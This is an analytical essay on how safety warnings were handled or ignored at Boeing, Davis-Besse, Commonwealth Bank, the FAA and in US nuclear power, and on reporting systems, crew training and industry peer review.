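Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had called the result catastrophic. Regulators assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not give the test result to the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to approve the aircraft.

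Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus already had a rival model on sale. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, and drawing attention to the new software would have made that training more likely.

A second warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle. In 2018 he told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff were making mistakes, and recommended stopping the production line. Boeing kept it running. Investigators did not trace either crash to the factory, so Pierson's warning is evidence of how Boeing treated bad news but doesn't help to explain the crashes.

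After the crashes, Boeing introduced a reporting portal called Speak Up, a chief safety officer and a campaign with the slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen". Congress ordered an independent review, published in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). Under Boeing's ODA, the FAA lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf, and they have to act independently of the company that pays them.

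The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews at all levels of the company. It found a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and other employees. Boeing had adopted Reason's components of a safety culture, but the panel considered its implementation inadequate and confusing. Staff doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the employees who act for the FAA, but managers could still influence those employees' pay and lay-off ranking.

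The panel noticed that Boeing paid attention to "Speak" in its slogan but little or none to the other two verbs, "Seek" and "Listen". This judgement rests partly on how few questions Boeing's staff asked the panel's experts. That evidence is weaker, because some interviewees mentioned that company lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and people who think they are being audited tend not to ask questions. The findings from the surveys and documents don't have this problem, but outsiders can't fully check them because non-disclosure agreements kept the panel from publishing Boeing's confidential material. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

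### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door-sized piece of fuselage blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 as it climbed through 14,830 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The piece, called a "door plug", fills an opening that some airlines use as an exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US air accidents. Its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing since the aircraft left the factory, and that the aircraft had flown 154 times.

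Boeing's staff had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that a supplier could replace five damaged rivets. Boeing's rules required staff to create a removal record first, which would have triggered an inspection once the plug was back in place. An entry made in the factory's tracking system the day before had noted this requirement, but nobody created the record. The only member of the door team with substantial experience of these plugs was on leave, and the four colleagues whom investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years. Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no door specialists were on shift. At about 6.39 pm, an employee texted colleagues a photograph of the area. It shows bolts missing from three of the four positions, but the messages were about refitting the cabin interior.

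The problem with removal records was well known. Boeing's instructions for these records ran to more than 50 pages and listed more cases where staff didn't need a record than cases where they did. Boeing revised them substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The instructions came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA between 2018 and 2023, and Boeing itself had reported nine of those cases. Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instructions between January 2019 and April 2024, some of them after the accident.

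Boeing investigated these reports, issued reminders to staff and ran workshops. One manager told the investigators that each time people failed to follow the instructions, the company added a clarification, which made the document more complicated. The FAA accepted all of these fixes. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals, which was still under way when the plug blew out.

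Production pressure is harder to establish. Boeing had cut 737 production from about 52 aircraft a month to fewer than 10, lost many experienced workers, and then hired quickly to raise output again. It did not assess the risk of relying on so many beginners. Several production workers mentioned pressure to the NTSB, but most of them didn't consider it excessive, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. Some feared reprisals for speaking up, while others felt comfortable raising concerns.

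The board planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture for October 2024, but a seven-week strike intervened. The board then decided that the answers would no longer reflect conditions in the factory in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture or say whether there was harmful pressure on the production line. Such restraint is unusual after an accident with so many earlier warnings, and it makes the board's other findings easier to trust.

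### The reactor at Davis-Besse

Many nuclear reactors use boric acid in their cooling water, and it corrodes steel if it leaks. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, staff saw signs of a leak for years. Filters inside the building clogged with rust-coloured deposits so quickly that workers had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. During a shutdown in 2000, they found hardened, reddish deposits on the reactor's lid and removed only some of them. Engineers had been asking since 1990 for larger openings so they could inspect and clean the whole lid, but the company kept postponing the work.

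In August 2001, after one plant had found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through its reactor lid, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told operators to look for similar cracks. It wanted the plants most at risk to finish checking by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, asked to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but their managers agreed to a compromise that let it run until 16 February.

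In March, workers repairing one of the tubes found a hole beside it about the size of a football. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the cooling water, which is under very high pressure when the reactor runs.

*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's inspector general, concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. It also found that the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the law required the operator to provide reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected these conclusions and said the decision had been made on safety grounds.

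The delay probably did little physical harm, because the acid had been corroding the lid for years and six more weeks can't have changed the hole much. But the plant ran for those six weeks with a lid that might have burst. FirstEnergy's failure was more serious. Its own investigators found that managers had put production first and done the minimum that regulations required. Staff had seen the deposits, but the company treated them as a cleaning problem and didn't find out where they came from.

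That resembles the way NASA got used to damaged O-rings, but at Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. Juries later convicted two former employees. People have no reason to hide something they consider normal, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation when they hide a problem.

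### Financial success at Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency accused the Commonwealth Bank of Australia of filing more than 53,000 reports of large cash deposits late. Customers had made the deposits at a new type of machine, and some of the money belonged to criminals. The bank later admitted breaking the law and paid a penalty of A$700 million. Scandals over financial advice and life insurance had already damaged its reputation.

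The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, appointed three outsiders to find out why the Commonwealth Bank kept getting into trouble despite its money and talent. The *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018) concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". The bank was good at managing financial risks, such as borrowers not repaying, but much worse at managing non-financial risks, such as breaking the law, mistreating customers and running faulty systems.

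Internal auditors gave the bank's controls on money laundering their worst rating, red, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. The reports went to the board's audit committee, which neither pressed executives hard enough to fix the problems nor asked why they kept recurring. Below the board, responsibility was spread across so many committees that it was often unclear who had to act. Executives valued consensus and trusted one another's good intentions, so few challenged colleagues whose deadlines kept slipping. Handling risk poorly also had little effect on their bonuses.

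The bank was under different commercial pressure from NASA because it had no launch date to meet. It was making nearly A$10 billion a year and customers rated it highly, which its executives took as evidence that the business was in good order. A run of successful flights had the same effect at NASA. But profit is very weak evidence that a bank reports suspicious deposits, and a safe landing is only slightly better evidence that a seal will hold in the cold.

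### Where each warning stopped

For each case, the table shows which of the five steps failed, from noticing a hazard to protecting the person who reported it. In some cases, more than one step failed.

| Case | Who knew | Step at which the chain broke | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers; Marshall's managers | Step 3: Marshall did not tell the senior officials | A launch already delayed; a contractor's wish to please its customer |
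| Columbia | Engineers assessing the foam strike | Step 3: the request reached the mission's manager without its authors or their reasons | A fixed date for the space station |
| Boeing: 737 MAX | A test pilot and some engineers | Step 3: the regulator did not receive the test result | Competition with Airbus; a penalty for extra training |
| Boeing: door plug | Factory staff, managers and the FAA | Step 4: reports led to reminders and revisions that did not solve the problem | Rising output with new staff; effect unproven |
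| Davis-Besse | Plant staff and managers | Steps 2 and 4: staff gave the regulator misleading reports, and managers postponed repairs | The cost of a shutdown |
| Commonwealth Bank | Internal auditors and the board's audit committee | Step 4: the committee accepted slow or incomplete repairs | High profits, which made the warnings seem minor |

In most of these cases, the failure came after somebody had spoken up. A company that responded by urging its staff to report more would have misunderstood the problem in nearly every case, as Boeing seems to have done with its slogan. The door plug and the bank are the most awkward examples for designers of reporting systems, because the reports reached people with the power to act, who did act but didn't check whether it had worked.

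Fear of punishment, the fifth step, doesn't appear in the table because none of the inquiries shows that it decided the outcome. But it may have kept some people quiet at the second step, and investigators might never learn that those people had noticed anything.

### What inquiries cannot show

That possibility is a reason to be careful with the table. Investigators find warnings that left a record, such as an e-mail, an audit report or a faxed chart. They are likely to miss a technician who saw something odd and said nothing, because there is no record and the technician may not admit it after people have died. The NTSB, for example, still doesn't know who opened or closed the door plug. Inquiries therefore probably overstate how often chains break at the third or fourth step and miss many of the breaks at the first two.

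Witnesses also know the outcome when they tell an inquiry what they would have done. The director of Marshall told the Rogers Commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. He may have believed this, but it was easy to say in February 1986, after the Challenger accident. The commission's view that informed officials would very probably have postponed the launch depends partly on answers like his.

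Investigators have the same difficulty. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people who know how an event turned out rate that outcome as more likely than people who don't, and are largely unaware that the knowledge has influenced them. Because of this hindsight bias, Boisjoly's charts look like an obvious reason to stop the launch to somebody who knows that the O-rings failed. But Hardy, who took part in the call, remembered a discussion much like those on "many flight readiness issues on many previous occasions".

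If Hardy was right, engineers had raised serious objections before other launches, managers had discussed them, and the shuttle had returned safely. Nobody has counted those launches. No inquiry counted how many reactors ran with deposits on their lids, or how many banks left red audit reports open for years without a scandal, either. Without such counts, an inquiry can show that a fault contributed to one disaster, but not how much the fault raises the risk of disaster in general.

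Boeing is a partial exception, because regulators looked at the rest of the fleet. After the accident the FAA ordered inspections of 171 aircraft of the same model, built in the same factory with the same confusing instructions, and every plug that inspectors checked had its four bolts. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, said in the news release *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA". The record of compliance cases supports her. But the inspections suggest that an organisation can have these deficiencies for years and only rarely produce an aircraft with a missing door bolt, which helps explain why people inside it weren't more worried.

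The teleconference before the Challenger launch shows how looking only at failures can mislead. Participants compared flights that had returned with damaged seals. Both a cold flight and a warm one had damage, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission later added the undamaged flights, which provided most of the evidence that cold was dangerous. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had some damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer.

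## Reporting, crew training and safety management in aviation

Since 1976, American aviation has collected reports of the errors and near misses that accident inquiries leave out. Airlines also teach crews to challenge their captains, and airlines must run safety management systems. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but so much changed at once that it is hard to credit any one programme.

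### From a pilot's report to an alert

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people aboard died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) describes how that crew reported the incident to United's anonymous internal reporting scheme. United warned its other pilots and notified the FAA, but nobody had a reliable way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

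The FAA announced a national reporting programme in 1975, but people were reluctant to report to the agency that could punish them. Aero Crew News' *NASA’s ASRS* likens it to "confessing a crime to the police". The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and climbs 400 feet above the assigned altitude. The pilot reports this on a form with a strip at the top for name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the report is handled. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read it within five working days. If the chart looks dangerous, they can alert its publisher without naming the pilot. An analyst may also telephone the pilot to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip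 as proof of filing, deletes anything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original. Some anonymised reports go into a public database.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports, and NASA promises not to release them. The exceptions are reports of crimes, which NASA refers to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents, which it refers to the NTSB and the FAA. NASA leaves the names on the reports in both cases.

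Filing also gives the pilot limited immunity. The FAA may still learn about the altitude error from radar and record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
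- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

This gives pilots a stronger reason to report an error if they think radar caught it than if they think nobody noticed. NASA doesn't verify the reports either, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The database can therefore show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

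The system has clearly succeeded in getting people to report. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and the FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. How well the system acts on reports is harder to judge. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an account of the first quarter's work, lists 1,464 reports and 130 alerts, about one alert for every 11 reports. In February 2026 there were 8,846 reports and 36 alerts, about one for every 246. Pilots may now report more routine slips, and several people often report the same event, so the lower rate of alerts doesn't prove that analysts are missing hazards. But the system has been short of money at times. Linda Connell, then its director, told InvestigateWest that analysts read every report but fully processed only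 about a fifth.

Some alerts lead to quick repairs. In 2023 one prompted Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted X that crews found hard to see, and another led the FAA to correct a chart. NASA can't order such repairs, and it deliberately stays out of decisions about what to fix. Connell argues in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that even a slight appearance of bias would make people less willing to report. This independence protects reporters, but it also means that nobody at NASA is responsible for making sure hazards are removed. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

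### Teaching crews to challenge the captain

Reports to ASRS also helped NASA researchers develop crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information, divide up work and question one another's decisions. Two accidents in the late 1970s had made the need for this training obvious.

In March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 started its take-off in fog at Tenerife without clearance, while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. KLM's flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft had left the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, answered emphatically that it had, and neither the engineer nor the first officer pressed the point. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident.

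In December 1978 the captain of United Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while dealing with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level, but neither said plainly that they had to land at once. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB recommended teaching captains to involve their crews in decisions and other cockpit crew to be assertive.

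One widely taught method, devised by the airline pilot Robert Besco, has four steps of increasing force. On Flight 173, the engineer might first have asked how much fuel the captain expected to land with. If that had no effect, the engineer would have warned that the tanks would be empty in 15 minutes. The third step is to challenge the plan and say that they should turn for the airport now. The last is an emergency warning, after which another pilot may have to take control. The early steps let a junior colleague raise a doubt without accusing the captain. Captains learn to ask for doubts before the flight and respond to them during it.

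Evaluations of CRM are encouraging but not conclusive. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined the results of 16 studies and found that training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts in 2001 and another 28 in 2006. They found that trainees usually liked the courses, but results for learning and behaviour were more mixed, and they couldn't tell whether CRM made organisations safer. Observers often judge behaviour in a simulator, where crews know they are being watched, so a good rating there doesn't guarantee that a tired first officer will speak up on a night flight two years later.

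Accidents are too rare to show whether crew resource management (CRM) training prevents them. An airline could train half its pilots, wait ten years and have no crashes in either group. The FAA also requires the training at all major airlines, so there is no untrained group for comparison. Supporters often cite United Flight 232, which lost its normal flight controls in 1989. The crew steered with the engines, helped by an instructor who was aboard as a passenger, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing. The captain gave CRM much of the credit. The flight illustrates the training's purpose, but a single case involving an exceptional crew can't show how the training affects average crews.

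### The dispatcher's signature

American airlines also divide the authority to start a flight. A dispatcher, who works on the ground and holds a federal certificate, plans the route, fuel and alternative airports with the captain. Under FAA rules for scheduled airlines, the two are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. Both must sign the release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely.

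The captain commands the aircraft in flight, but the dispatcher must follow its progress and pass on safety information. If either thinks the flight can't continue safely as planned, the captain has to change the plan unless there is no safer option.

This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to fly, as Thiokol's Robert Lund had expected on the night before the Challenger launch. A dispatcher who doubts that a flight is safe can withhold a signature without having to prove that it will crash. The dispatcher also has weather reports and traffic data that the captain may not have seen, and isn't in a cockpit with passengers waiting. But both work for the same airline, so both can face commercial pressure. The rule's effect on accidents is as hard to measure as that of CRM, because every scheduled US airline has to follow it.

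### Did pooled data cut the risk by 83 per cent?

The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997, the year a White House commission set a goal of cutting accidents by 80 per cent in a decade, according to AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*. CAST identifies which kinds of accident carry the most risk and agrees on measures against them, which airlines adopt voluntarily.

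The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) measures risk by adding up the share of people aboard who died in each accident, so the size of the aircraft doesn't matter. A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one "full planeload equivalent", and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. The total for 65 accidents over 23 years is 13.9.

Fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The FAA, which sponsors the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), credits the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

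The exact percentage deserves some caution, because a single crash can greatly change a year's death toll. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 380 deaths in 1996, 8 in 1997, 1 in 1998 and 3 in 2008, so the 83 per cent presumably comes from averages over several years and depends on the years chosen. The Flight Safety Foundation reports steadier figures from the NTSB. US airlines had 71 fatal accidents in the 18 years to 2000 and 23 in the following 17 years. The fatal share of all accidents fell from 12.5 per cent to 4.1 per cent, which implies that the total number of accidents barely changed, at about 570 in the first period and 560 in the second.

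Risk had also been falling long before CAST existed. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the worldwide risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight halved roughly every ten years for five decades. According to figures from the Flight Safety Foundation, it was one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one in 2.7 million in the next ten years. If American airlines had followed that trend, their risk would have fallen by about half. An 83 per cent fall leaves about a third of the risk that the trend would have left. CAST may deserve some credit for the difference, but other changes could also have contributed.

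Terrain warnings are the most important of these. When CAST began, a leading cause of fatal crashes was crews flying working aircraft into the ground without realising it, as on TWA 514. Newer equipment warns crews of terrain ahead well before impact. A report hosted by SKYbrary found that no US-registered aircraft with this equipment had crashed in this way. NBAA (2026), a business aviation association, credits the equipment with a 98 per cent fall in such incidents at airlines over two decades. CAST promoted the equipment, so this is partly its achievement, but the FAA also made the equipment compulsory, so airlines would have had to fit it even without CAST.

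The pooled data came too late to explain much of the fall. The FAA's main system for combining airlines' records, ASIAS, started only around 2008. By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 safety measures, and only the latest 22 relied on ASIAS data.

Pooled reports from several airlines later showed that the terrain warnings sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to take them less seriously. Analysts worked out what set off the false alerts, CAST agreed on two remedies, and reports of false alerts fell. An airline that sees only a few such alerts a year might never have found the pattern on its own.

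### Safety management systems

CAST deals with hazards that many airlines share, while a safety management system is meant to make each airline find its own hazards. Besides the basic cycle of hazard control, the FAA requires a policy that assigns responsibilities, safety training and communication, an executive accountable for safety, and a confidential way for employees to report concerns.

The FAA gives the example of a crew who abort a take-off because the tail has struck the runway. The airline traces the problem to passengers sitting too far back. It changes how it seats them, has flight attendants count them before departure, and then checks whether the new procedure works. The airline also has to do this kind of analysis before it makes a change, such as adding a new route or type of aircraft.

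All 70 scheduled US airlines met the March 2018 deadline for having an accepted safety management system. Any effect on fatal crashes is hard to see, because US passenger airlines had had none since February 2009.

In April 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to have a safety management system to companies that design and build aircraft, engines and propellers, and to charter and air-tour operators. Existing companies were given about three years to comply. Congress had ordered the change for manufacturers after the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing already had a voluntary system when the door plug blew out, so the main difference for Boeing is that the FAA can now enforce it.

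### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. KTVZ reported that it was the country's deadliest commercial aviation accident in more than 20 years. Both the airline, PSA, and the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had safety management systems and took part in ASIAS.

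The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac that passed under the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives the board's full analysis, including what was on record before the accident. Airline pilots alone had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024.

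| Record | What was in it | Why it did not change the route |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks, 2018 to early 2025 | 348 cases of a helicopter on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airliner | The FAA had not searched the data for such encounters |
| Automatic risk reports, June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 events around the airport | Reviewers mostly looked for broken rules and classed none as a near collision |
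| Controllers' proposals from 2013 onwards | Move or remove part of Route 4; mark danger areas on the pilots' chart | The FAA rejected them, with little explanation to those who made them |
| Required annual reviews of the route chart | No documented reviews | The FAA could not show that it had done any |
| Army hazard reports | None about near collisions | The brigade's pilots had filed no reports of any kind for a year |

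The controllers' proposals are the most damaging evidence because they were made before the accident, without the benefit of hindsight. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers from the tower suggested moving the route, and they repeated the suggestion in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its specifications reserved the term for hazards on the ground.

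Planes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so it was hard to tell whether Washington was worse than other busy airports. The NTSB has asked the FAA to create a definition and a public database.

Many of the people who could have reduced the danger didn't know they were contributing to it. Helicopters regularly set off collision warnings in airliners, but only the airliners' crews heard them. The FAA had no set process for telling the helicopter's operator afterwards. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

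Meanwhile, controllers and pilots had got used to the arrangement. The tower's operations manager described a habit of "just make it work" as traffic grew. An Army instructor admitted sometimes reporting a distant aircraft in sight before seeing it. On the night of the accident the helicopter crew twice said they could see the jet, but the recordings suggest they did not know they were about to hit it. One controller was managing both helicopters and airliners that evening, and in 2023 the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to log their reasons for combining the two jobs. This pattern is close to the drift that Rasmussen described, and the board cites both him and Vaughan.

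The FAA's inaction seems to have played a larger part than fear of reporting. Controllers had filed 520 confidential reports about the airport since 2011 and said they felt comfortable doing so. But some other air traffic staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist wouldn't speak to investigators until her retirement was final. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* names the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. It also lists errors by the helicopter crew and the tower, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong. The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the accident.

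### The FAA's surveys of its own culture

Until 2031, Congress requires the FAA to assess the safety culture of its Office of Aviation Safety each year. The office certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (National Academies, 2024) reviews the first two surveys.

The 2022 survey was mostly a general questionnaire about workplace norms, with 13 extra questions, ten of them about reporting concerns. Staff saw the organisation as more "passive/defensive" than senior managers wanted it to be. But only 30 per cent of staff responded, and some couldn't see how the questions related to their work. The committee agreed with the FAA's decision to drop the questionnaire, because drawing conclusions about safety from it took "a considerable inferential leap".

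For 2023 the FAA wrote a new survey based on ten traits of safety culture from the IAEA. Each person received a random 20 of its more than 80 questions, two for each trait, and finished in under eight minutes on average. The response rate rose to 37 per cent, far below the 70 per cent or more that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets. FAA officials concluded that staff felt they could speak up without fear of retribution. The weaker areas were leaders' explanations of their decisions and the use of lessons to improve oversight.

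Respondents included a similar mix of managers and front-line staff to the workforce as a whole. The results could still be biased, because employees who fear retaliation may also distrust a promise of anonymity and ignore the survey. The committee put little weight on the scores. It saw surveys mainly as a way to start conversations between managers and staff, and wanted the FAA to use interviews and focus groups as well.

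The required survey could not have revealed the problems at the Washington tower because it doesn't cover the part of the FAA that employs air traffic controllers. The NTSB has recommended that an independent panel review the safety culture in that part of the agency.

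## Peer review and regulation of safety culture in nuclear power

Two organisations inspect American nuclear plants for safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' owners created and fund, has no legal power over them. The plants' safety record has improved greatly since INPO began work, but INPO's best-known success depended on the NRC's power to close a plant.

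### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Eighteen months earlier, operators had made the same mistake at Davis-Besse in Ohio, but that reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned colleagues in a memo that the mistake could be far more serious in other circumstances, and urged them to send operators clear instructions. The company still hadn't sent any when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later.

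The *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), by a commission that President Carter appointed under John Kemeny, concluded that the main problems lay with people and organisations rather than equipment. The report found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that the agency did not put overall safety first. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. According to GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's audit office, the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but considered most of them unimportant.

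The first international report on Chernobyl blamed the operators almost entirely, because it relied on Soviet officials' account in Vienna. INSAG's 1992 revision for the IAEA gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Control rods are meant to slow a reactor down, but at Chernobyl a rod lowered from its highest position first sped up the reaction near the bottom of the core. The operators had raised almost all the rods, so the emergency shutdown probably made the power surge worse.

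Soviet engineers had discovered this flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to correct it, but never did, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The regulator had approved the design even though it broke many of the country's own standards.

INSAG also withdrew some of its accusations against the operators, including the claim that they broke a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts. No such rule existed. It still criticised them severely for changing the test on the spot. The plan called for 700 megawatts, and when the crew couldn't reach that level, they continued at 200 without stopping to think. Soviet psychologists found that the staff were much like those at other Soviet plants, so replacing them with an average crew would probably not have helped.

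In both cases, an incident at a similar plant had revealed the danger, but the operators who needed to know about it never learned of it. The Kemeny Commission wanted stricter regulation and also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, less than two months after the commission reported.

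### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO's main tool is a regular inspection by people who run other plants. Around 2010, when the United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites, it worked like this:

1. Every two years, INPO assembles a team of about 20 for each site. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other companies for this inspection only.
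2. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site. It watches people work, tests crews in a simulator and looks at the plant's safety culture. It doesn't use a checklist, because INPO wants to discourage box-ticking.
3. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the plant replies with a plan for fixing its problems. INPO shares useful lessons with other plants but removes the plant's name.
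4. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.
5. The owners' joint insurer may look at the grades in INPO's office, and charges top-rated plants lower premiums. A company that left INPO might lose its insurance.

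About 40 per cent of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A 5 means the plant should shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. INPO has since added continuous monitoring between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes data that let a company compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

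Chief executives accept pressure from INPO partly because they can suffer for one another's mistakes. Joseph Rees, an American scholar of regulation, called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. After Three Mile Island, owners feared that a second accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the same concern led them to give INPO authority to put pressure on individual members.

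Under American law, if damage claims from an accident exceed the plant's own $500 million of insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute too. According to the NRC's *United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), owners can owe about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

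Sharing was also easier because most electricity companies had regional monopolies when INPO began, so one company could show another how it trained its operators without losing customers.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in December 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO wasn't satisfied with the company's response, so it sent more inspectors, arranged more meetings and wrote increasingly detailed letters to the company's executives.

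On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep or inattentive in the control room. The company then had to persuade the NRC that it could restart the plant safely. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO examined the company's recovery plan and condemned it as seriously flawed. INPO was so critical of the management that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

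People in the industry took this as proof of INPO's influence. But after 27 months of private pressure alone, the plant was still unsafe enough for the NRC to close it. INPO's criticism became much harder to ignore once the company was losing money every day and needed permission to restart. The NRC could have kept the plant closed without INPO, but would have had less chance of persuading the directors to replace the company's leaders. Rees, too, sees the NRC's power as essential to INPO's.

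Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) gives a more optimistic account, in which INPO's success does not come from federal authority or costly penalties. It quotes a chief executive who considers the involvement of chief executives the key to success. That may be true in an ordinary year, when an executive mainly wants to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues, but embarrassment was not enough at Peach Bottom, where the executives had already put up with it.

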